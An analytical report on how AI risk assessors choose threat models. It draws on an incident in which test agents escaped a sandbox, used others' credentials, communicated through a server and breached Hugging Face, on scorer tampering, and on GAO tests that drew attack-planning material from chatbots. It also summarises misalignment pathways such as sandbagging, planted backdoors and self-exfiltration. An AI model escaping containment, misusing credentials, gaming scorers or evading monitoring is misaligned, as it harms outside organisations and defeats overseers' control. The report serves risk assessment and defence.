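- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. In unrelated training work that day, agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face.
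- On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the server out. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

By the end of June, an assessor with all these records could have written most of the threat model that came true in July. But the information had not reached everyone who needed it. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of these findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some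 should have triggered an earlier response.

### Testing can be the most dangerous stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and requires them during development as well only for models that reach "Critical". A prototype that would never be released could therefore be very good at hacking, but below Critical, without triggering either requirement.

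Testers also remove safeguards on purpose, because they learn little about what a thief could make a stolen model do if the model refuses to attack anything. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters and instructions that its customers' models have. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test.

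Removing the filters for a test looks safe if the danger is a criminal customer, because a test has no customers. But if the danger is the model itself, people are least protected from it during the test. The entry "cyberattack" on a list covers both dangers, so testers who rely on the list have no reason to ask which one applies.

Testers can switch off a model's refusals and still watch what it does. Before July, OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. The company says the monitors were not running on these evaluations.

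*AI Behind Closed Doors* drew attention in 2025 to the models that companies use internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't doing any work for OpenAI's staff, so an assessor who responded to the paper by adding "internal deployment" to a list might still have left out testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company had paused access. The spreadsheet agent shows that ordinary training can go wrong too.

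An assessor therefore needs to look at training, testing, internal use and release separately, because the people, tools and safeguards around a model differ across the four even when the model is the same. During training, a model may have thousands of copies running at once and no customers. A model used as an employee's assistant may have far fewer copies, but it can read the company's code and messages.

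The American state laws do better here because they cover development and internal use, but the attack fell far below their thresholds for casualties or damage. California's duty to report incidents might be more relevant, because it can apply when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI could reply that the tampering was meant to fool a scorer, not the agents' supervisors, and did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

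### Was it simply bad security?

An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that the July attack can be explained without a new theory of dangerous AI. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured sandbox, with its usual safeguards switched off. The essay compares such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. On this view, the lists already covered the threat, and OpenAI needed better security.

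The breaches at other companies give this view some support. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models had reached real organisations during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured tests, an engineering fault. Meta's framework already covered development, so covering a stage in a policy is not enough to prevent a breach during it.

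However, OpenAI repaired its security controls in early July, and agents got through again almost immediately by finding previously unknown flaws. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone would prevent similar incidents. The essay also claims that every high-profile incident took place in a setting designed to test a model's limits. That is true of the July attack, but the agents that first misused the server in May were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database.

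Poor security explains much of how the agents got out, but it explains less well why nobody stopped them for so long. OpenAI had the right kind of monitor but chose not to use it on these tests, and that was a decision about coverage.

Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a generous test because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

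An incident in September is better evidence because the engineers had not tuned the monitors to it. A model in training reached the internet through a different fault, a misconfigured system for looking up internet addresses. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One quick response can't establish how reliable the monitors are.

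### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI widened the scope of its safeguards in stages. In August it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the monitored models. In late September the company proposed guidelines that covered only reinforcement learning and left out both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

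OpenAI's post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into research (which includes training and testing), internal deployment and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI will train its frontier models without live internet access, and it now monitors them across most deployment settings, including all internal ones that involve tools.

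Each stage relies on different protections. During research, OpenAI depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how a model will behave. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that once employees start to use the model, it may have access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. A sandbox would get in the way of that work, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour. Assessors who approved the model in its sandbox would have to redo their assessment for this stage.

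This is a real change from a framework that tied most of its requirements to release. The post is less firm about who checks the decisions, saying that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review them. Stelling and colleagues criticised developers' frameworks for similar wording.

### The GAO's covert tests

The GAO tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other two to one about a physical attack on the power grid meant to cause economic damage. All four refused some requests, but each gave investigators usable material in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk (2026). The GAO combined this material with outside sources and its investigators' own experience, consulted experts, and judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

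The plans also had mistakes. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a chatbot overlooked, and an attack date when no event was scheduled. The GAO assessed whether the material could help someone plan an attack, which is a lower bar than whether the attack would work.

The agency ran one test on each of four chatbots. It agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance, that the results reflected one point in time, and that they could not support a comparison between platforms. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed about 6% of the time. The results are good evidence that determined people could get past the safeguards of the time, but they provide no useful estimate of how often this would happen or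 which chatbot was safest.

They also describe older products, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI later gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and it generally refused more of them and gave safer answers. The GAO's report includes no verification of this from outside the company. The test was also easier to pass than the original, because replaying fixed requests leaves out whatever else a person might try after a refusal.

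### Explosives and physical attacks on the lists

The chatbots were already on the market, so none of OpenAI's new stages would have brought these two scenarios into scope. The scenarios were out of scope because the lists don't name those threats.

| List | Does it name bombings or physical attacks on the grid? | Could they come in another way? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, under public safety or public security, if the developer decides that the risk is specific to the most advanced models |
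| California, New York and Illinois | Not when a person plans and carries out the attack | If a model acts without meaningful human oversight and the harm is large enough |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | No | The company could choose to add them |
| xAI | Not by name | "Malicious use" is broad enough |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Not by name | "Misuse" is broad enough |
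| MIT taxonomy | Yes, under "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" | Not needed |

Attacks on the power grid show how odd the boundary can be. The EU Code covers a model that helps someone cut off a city's electricity with malicious code. If the person damages the substations by hand instead, the attack no longer counts as cyber offence, even though hospitals lose power either way. An assessor who started from the power cut and worked backward to its possible causes would probably find both routes.

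The omission came despite earlier warnings. An earlier GAO paper on generative AI had listed advice on building weapons among the technology's harms, without limiting it to CBRN weapons. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and an OpenAI model gave detailed advice on bombing a sports venue, according to Reader.gr's *ChatGPT*, which cites The Guardian. The tests ran without some of the filters that protect public versions.

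Developers may still have good reasons to leave explosives off a list of the most severe risks. In 1995, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. A similar attack today would exceed California's casualty threshold but fall well short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It might also fail OpenAI's "net new" test, because people could already carry out such attacks in 2021. Even if California's statute named explosives, its exemption for publicly available information might exclude them.

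These exclusions depend on how much the chatbots add, which the GAO did not measure. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained the tests had no baseline. To create one, researchers could give two groups the same planning task, let only one group use a chatbot, and ask experts to grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope.

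A company can leave explosives off its list and still restrict help with them. All four chatbots refused some of the investigators' requests, and Google told the GAO that its public policy bans outputs that enable dangerous activities. The omission matters when these safeguards fail. OpenAI's 2025 framework would require the company to reduce the risk before releasing a model that gave terrorists serious help with a biological weapon, but it sets no threshold that would delay the release of a model much better than its predecessors at planning bombings.

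## How can an assessor choose when no list is complete?

An assessor who copied the EU Code's four mandatory risks in early 2026 would have missed the bombing that GAO staff planned with chatbots that spring. Adding "explosives" to the list closes that gap but doesn't show how many others remain. An assessor therefore needs some idea of how much a list omits, and a way of choosing from it that accounts for the omissions.

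### What an assessor can fail to know

Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. This gives four combinations, often called a Rumsfeld matrix after the American defence secretary who made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous.

| Combination | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Known known (aware, understood) | A system exploits a badly designed reward in a way that testers can reproduce | Measurement |
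| Unknown known (not aware, but understood) | The usual tests skip an unusual case that experts could have predicted | Monitoring after release, rigorous tests, reviews of assumptions |
| Known unknown (aware, not understood) | A new model might suddenly become much more capable, in ways that are hard to predict | Scenarios and projections |
| Unknown unknown (neither) | Several factors combine into a failure that nobody has imagined | Repeated assessment, and a buffer in the risk estimate |

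Unknown knowns are the easiest to fix because somebody already has the information. For example, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the July attack. An assessor who asked them what had surprised them recently might have added that threat to the list in time.

Nobody can give an example of an unknown unknown, because describing one makes it known. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the broadest difficulties in the effects on society, where some risks are neither recognised nor understood. Technical features are easier to measure. If they are right, an assessor who tests only the model is looking where there are the fewest unknown risks.

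### How nuclear engineers treat missing risks

Nuclear engineers call this problem completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whatever an analysis leaves out. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission separates it from uncertainty about numbers, such as how often a pump fails, and uncertainty about models, such as whether an equation describes the failure correctly. Analysts may omit something knowingly, as when they study a reactor at full power but not during refuelling, or they may not know it exists.

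When engineers know that a study omits a risk, they can analyse that risk, use deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show that it is too small to affect the decision, or limit the decision to what the study covers. For example, a study that leaves out refuelling could support a change to the rules for running at full power, but not to the rules for refuelling.

No calculation can do the same for a risk that nobody has thought of. Nuclear plants rely instead on safety margins, monitoring and "defence in depth", which means several layers of protection that don't all depend on the same thing. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor, but the operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water, even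 though no one had planned for a fire started by a candle.

AI assessors can copy the treatment of known omissions with little change, but defence in depth is harder to copy. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each sector combines probability estimates with firm requirements for events it considers unacceptable. An engineer can show that a containment wall will withstand a given pressure, but developers can't offer a similar guarantee about a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and they did not design its internal parts individually.

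Layers of protection around an AI system can also share a weakness. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the same trick may fool both. Someone assessing AI risks therefore needs a larger allowance for unknown risks than a nuclear engineer does, but has less evidence for deciding its size.

### Anthropic's claim that its list is sufficient

Anthropic made an unusually explicit claim about completeness in its risk report of August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains and criticises the claim. According to the post, the company divides catastrophic harm from misaligned models into harm that was deliberately engineered and harm that arises by itself. It then divides the second kind into eight listed pathways and everything else. Claim 7, "threat modeling is sufficient", is that the risk from everything else is low.

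The eight pathways come in pairs:

- A model quietly holds back effort on safety research, or actively undermines it.
- It plants backdoors in code, or corrupts training data, to help later misaligned models.
- It copies itself to outside computers and operates on its own, or keeps running undetected inside the company.
- It undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

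As the post describes it, Anthropic argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that these eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of. It adds that each is either unlikely or something it would detect or mitigate before harm occurred. The post's author is right to find this unsatisfying, because even a strong case that the eight pathways are safe has no bearing on whether there are others.

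The careful search is some evidence, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a draft list lacks an important pathway. The company then searches for missing pathways and finds none. If such a search would find a missing pathway nine times out of ten, the chance that one is still missing is:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the search would succeed only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 41%. To support Claim 7, Anthropic would therefore need to show how well its search works. It could ask outsiders to list pathways without seeing Anthropic's list, or give its analysts a description of a system from before it failed and check whether they find the pathway that led to the failure.

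Two things support the claim. The eight pathways are broad, so many new scenarios would fit inside one of them, and the list seems fairly stable. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an earlier case with nine pathways. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) numbered its pathways up to eight and had a separate section for "other pathways". But the same company wrote all three lists, and people who revisit their own work tend to repeat their earlier findings.

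Anthropic's breaches during tests suggest a possible gap in the eight pathways. Suppose a later model, also in an authorised test, disables a hospital's network to get data for its task. It has not copied itself or hidden from Anthropic, and a hospital is neither an AI developer nor a government, so the case doesn't clearly fit any of the pathways. Anthropic could reply that the damage would fall short of a catastrophe, as it did in the real breaches. That reply would be less convincing if the model could disable a hundred hospitals at once.

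Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

Claim 7 is also narrower than its title suggests. It concerns catastrophes from misalignment, one of three threat models in the August report, alongside automated research and chemical and biological weapons. The report does not assess job losses or misinformation, so even a perfect defence of Claim 7 would not show that Anthropic's list covers the threat surface.

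### Estimating what two teams missed

Ecologists have a way to count fish that they haven't caught. They net some, mark them and put them back, and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists of threats if two teams draw them up separately. Suppose team A lists 40 threat models, team B lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is:

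(40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Team A found 20 of the 30 threats on team B's list, or two thirds. If team A also found two thirds of all the threats that exist, then the 40 threats it found are two thirds of a total of 60. Together the teams found 50 different threats, so about 10 remain unseen. The same figures roughly measure how well each team searches, which is the evidence missing from Claim 7.

The formula depends on the two searches being independent, and searches for AI threats rarely are. Suppose that 90 threats exist and that 20 of them appear in well-known published lists, which both teams have read.

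| | Exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In well-known lists | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Not in those lists | 70 | 20 | 14 | 4 | 40 |
| **Total** | **90** | **40** | **30** | **20** | **40** |

The teams still have lists of 40 and 30 threats with 20 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 60, which would leave 10 unseen. But 40 are actually unseen. The estimate is too low because most of the overlap comes from the teams' shared reading, not from there being few threats left to find.

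An assessor can partly correct for this by setting aside every threat that appears in the published lists and applying the formula to the rest. In this example that gives (20 × 14) ÷ 4 = 70, which is exactly right. But the correction is fragile because it depends on only four matches. Three matches would give an estimate of 93, and five would give 56.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a match. "Fake invoices" and "payment fraud" might be the same threat or two different ones. If a stricter reader accepted only 15 of the original 20 matches, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80.

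Teams with very different backgrounds, such as security engineers and labour economists, can produce the opposite error, because their lists may overlap so little that the formula gives far too high a total. Shared reading seems the more likely problem in practice, especially if both teams ask the same language model for ideas. To reduce it, one team could work from published lists while the other works only from incident records and interviews with people the system affects.

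Even a good estimate doesn't show how serious the unseen threats are. The ten unseen ones might be minor scams, or they might include the worst threat of all. The estimate also leaves out threats that neither team could have found, however long it searched, because they don't affect the overlap. The result is most useful to an assessor as a warning that if two teams' lists overlap very little, neither team should claim its list is nearly complete.

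### Has the MIT repository run out of new risks?

The MIT repository has grown from 43 documents to 74 since August 2024, while its subdomains have increased only from 23 to 24. This may be saturation, meaning that further searching turns up almost nothing new, or the subdomains may be so broad that nearly any new risk fits into one of them.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives approximate figures for each version.

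| Version | Documents added | Risk categories added | Average per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

New documents still add roughly as many entries as the original ones did. But two documents can list the same risk in different words, so these counts can't rule out saturation.

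The content of the new documents is more informative. The December 2025 additions include a paper on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and another on AI systems that carry out scientific experiments. A robot that drops a patient and a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose could both go under "lack of capability or robustness", but they need different tests and safeguards. A new threat model can therefore be filed under an existing subdomain without anyone noticing that it is new.

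To test saturation better, the researchers could first merge entries that describe the same cause, steps and victims, then add the documents in random order and count how many new threat models each one contributes. If the last ten documents contributed two in total, the literature would be close to saturation. If they contributed fifty, the number of subdomains would have stayed stable mostly because the subdomains are broad.

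For now, the evidence favours broad categories, though it doesn't rule out some saturation. Even a flat curve would show only that this literature had stopped producing new ideas.

### Breadth or depth?

The best argument for covering many threats is that an assessor often learns more from a brief look at a neglected threat than from another month on a familiar one. If a team has spent 60 days on cyberattacks and none on how its model affects people in debt, one day on debt could reveal a problem nobody had considered. Omitted threats also count as zero in any total, as the comparison of methods A and B showed.

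Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) widened the scope of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* for reasons like these. Their November 2024 draft concentrated on malicious use of dangerous capabilities. After workshops and the second draft of the EU Code, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They argue that a narrow focus on misuse leaves out long-term effects that could change society, such as the decline of democratic norms. They also say that their eight categories are not exhaustive, and note in a footnote that they left out environmental risks.

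The best argument for depth is that a brief look can give the wrong answer. Suppose an assessor spends a day on biological weapons and finds that a model answers most questions about viruses correctly. A month's work might show that the hardest step is a laboratory skill the model can't teach, or that the model helps most with that step. The risk estimate could rise or fall by a factor of a hundred. Developers also need this detail to design safeguards, because they can't block a step they haven't identified.

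Touzet and colleagues partly support this side. They find that published scenarios usually concentrate on one area, such as cyber risks, and often don't trace the full path from hazard to harm. Most public estimates measure what models can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate. By this standard, even the threats that get the most attention still need deeper work. In Anthropic's first misalignment safety case, each of the nine pathways got a couple of pages of argument, supported by a few dozen smaller claims. Doing the same for 40 threat models would take at least 80 pages.

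An assessor can get much of the benefit of both breadth and depth by looking briefly at every threat, then spending most of the time on those that could change the decision. If a regulator allows $150 million of expected harm a year, a threat that would cause between $10,000 and $1 million needs no further work, though the estimate spans a factor of a hundred. A threat that would cause between $10 million and $1 billion needs a great deal more work because the limit falls within that range. This method depends on honest ranges at the first stage, since an assessor who writes "$1 million" when the true answer could be $500 million will drop a threat that might exceed the limit.

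### A procedure for choosing

These steps put the brief look first and leave a record that other people can check:

1. Fix the scope: the system, its tools, its users, the period and the stage of the model's life. Ziosi and colleagues say that the scope should also include unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.
2. Take a common core list, so that the result can be compared with other assessments.
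3. Add threat models that arise from this particular system and its surroundings.
4. Place each threat in a band for likelihood and a band for severity, with each band covering a factor of ten. The UK's National Risk Register uses a similar grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.
5. Record every exclusion and the reason for it.
6. Keep an allowance for threats that aren't on the list.
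7. Name the events that will reopen the list.

The bands are wide because many people could explain why they think the chance of a biological attack is closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 1 in 100, but few could defend a figure as precise as 0.013%.

### The procedure applied to a bookkeeping agent

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that will keep the accounts of 200,000 small firms. The agent reads their email, pays their bills and wages, and can write and run code. The team assessing it decides to cover the first year after release, and to assess training and internal use separately.

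For the core list, the team writes one threat model for each of the four risks in the EU Code. One of these covers a biological attack, which a team of accountants and software engineers might never have considered. It is relevant because the agent runs on a general-purpose model, which a customer could ask about viruses. The team then adds two threat models based on the agent's work. Criminals could hide instructions in invoices to redirect payments, and a long failure of the agent could leave thousands of firms unable to pay their staff.

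The team measures all harm in dollars and counts each death as $10 million. That figure is a value judgement, and a different one would change the results. Likelihood means the chance that the agent causes harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

| Threat model | Where it came from | Likelihood in the year | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist gets help with a biological attack | Core list | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
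| A gang gets help with an attack on a power company | Core list | 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| The agent breaks into another firm's computers to finish a task | Core list | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| A lender uses the agent to frighten thousands of debtors into worse loans | Core list | 1 in 10 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Hidden text in invoices redirects payments | Added | Nearly certain | $10 million | $10 million |
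| A long failure stops wages at thousands of firms | Added | 1 in 10 | $100 million | $10 million |
| **Total** | | | | **$132 million** |

Each figure stands for a band. "1 in 100" covers anything from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 30, and the severity bands are equally wide.

The team decides to examine a threat more closely if its expected harm is at least $5 million or its severity is at least $1 billion. The severity rule keeps the team from dropping unlikely disasters too early. The break-in and the frightened debtors meet neither condition, so the team stops work on them to save time, but it still counts $1 million for each in the total because they could still cause harm.

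The team also considers a seventh threat, the gradual loss of junior bookkeeping jobs, and excludes it because most of the harm would come after the first year. It records this reason in the log, along with the fact that there is no estimate and that it has sent its data to the labour ministry. Readers can then see that the exclusion was not based on how serious the harm is. If the ministry never replies, the gap in coverage remains, and the summary of the assessment should mention it.

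The regulator in this example allows $150 million of expected harm. The team reserves $50 million of that for unlisted threats, which leaves $100 million for the listed ones. The agent's total is $132 million, so it fails, though it would pass without the reserve. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety for this kind of uncertainty. No formula gives the right size, so the team should set the margin before it sees the total.

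A percentage would be a poor way to set the reserve, because the team that missed the most would get the smallest one. The two teams in the earlier example found 50 threats and missed an estimated 10, so the percentage might be 20%, which would add about $26 million to the total of $132 million. If the team had forgotten the biological attack, its total would be $32 million and the reserve only about $6 million. A fixed reserve avoids this, and the regulator could make it larger for a team that searched alone or consulted no outsiders. Even so, $50 million would not cover one unlisted threat as serious as the biological attack.

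### One unlikely threat can decide the result

The biological attack is the least likely of the six threats but accounts for about three quarters of the total. The table shows what happens if the team leaves it out or changes its likelihood by a factor of ten, with everything else the same.

| Likelihood of the biological attack | Its expected harm | Total | Compared with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
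| 1 in 10,000 (the team's estimate) | $100 million | $132 million | Over |
| Left out | Not counted | $32 million | Under |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1,032 million | Over |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $42 million | Under |

By comparison, if the attack on the power company were ten times more likely, the original total would rise to $222 million, and if it were ten times less likely, the total would fall to $123 million. The agent fails either way, so the team needs only a rough estimate of that threat.

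The team has to be more careful with the biological attack, because its estimate of expected harm could be ten times too high or too low even if it has chosen the right band for both likelihood and severity. A year without an attack would barely help to distinguish a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may span too wide a range to show which side of a threshold a model is on.

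The team can use this to decide where to spend its remaining time. It could test whether the model helps untrained people with the hardest steps, or add a filter for dangerous biology questions. If the filter cut the likelihood by a factor of ten, the total would fall to $42 million. The agent's approval would then depend on that filter, so the team would have to test it thoroughly and check that nobody could switch it off without a new assessment.

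Adding everything together has a serious problem: one guess can control the whole result. Anyone could block a product by proposing a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of causing enormous damage, and a guess that is too low could get a dangerous product approved. Aviation deals with this partly by setting a separate limit for the worst outcomes. Wisakanto and colleagues cite requirements that the chance of a catastrophic failure be less than one in a billion per flight hour.

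The team could similarly report $32 million for the five other threats and set a separate limit on the likelihood of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. It would still have to estimate that likelihood, and the estimate would be just as uncertain, but readers could see which part of the result depends on it. A large reduction in invoice fraud could also no longer offset a small increase in the chance of such an attack.

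### When to reopen the list

Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with new evaluations, incidents and red-team results. Specific triggers are harder to ignore than a promise to keep the list under review. For the bookkeeping agent, the team could reopen the list if:

- the agent gets a new tool, such as the ability to open bank accounts;
- the number of customers passes one million;
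- a test shows that the model helps with a laboratory step it used to get wrong;
- one agent sends another firm's agent a message that nobody asked for;
- a similar product causes an incident that isn't on the list.

Each trigger needs a named person who must act on it. In June, OpenAI would have relied less on the judgement of the staff on call if it had required them to reopen the threat list after any unexpected communication between agents.

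Triggers work badly for harm that nobody notices. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise the common assumption in risk assessment that harms are rare and obvious, and that developers can fix them once they appear. If letters frighten a debtor into taking out a worse loan, he will probably blame himself or the lender, and may never learn that an AI agent wrote the letters.

The team therefore needs to hold some reviews without waiting for an incident. Twice a year, it could ask a few people who haven't seen the list to write their own, then compare the lists. Staff from a debt advice charity would be a good choice, since they read such letters every day and are unlikely to have read the same papers on AI risk as the team.
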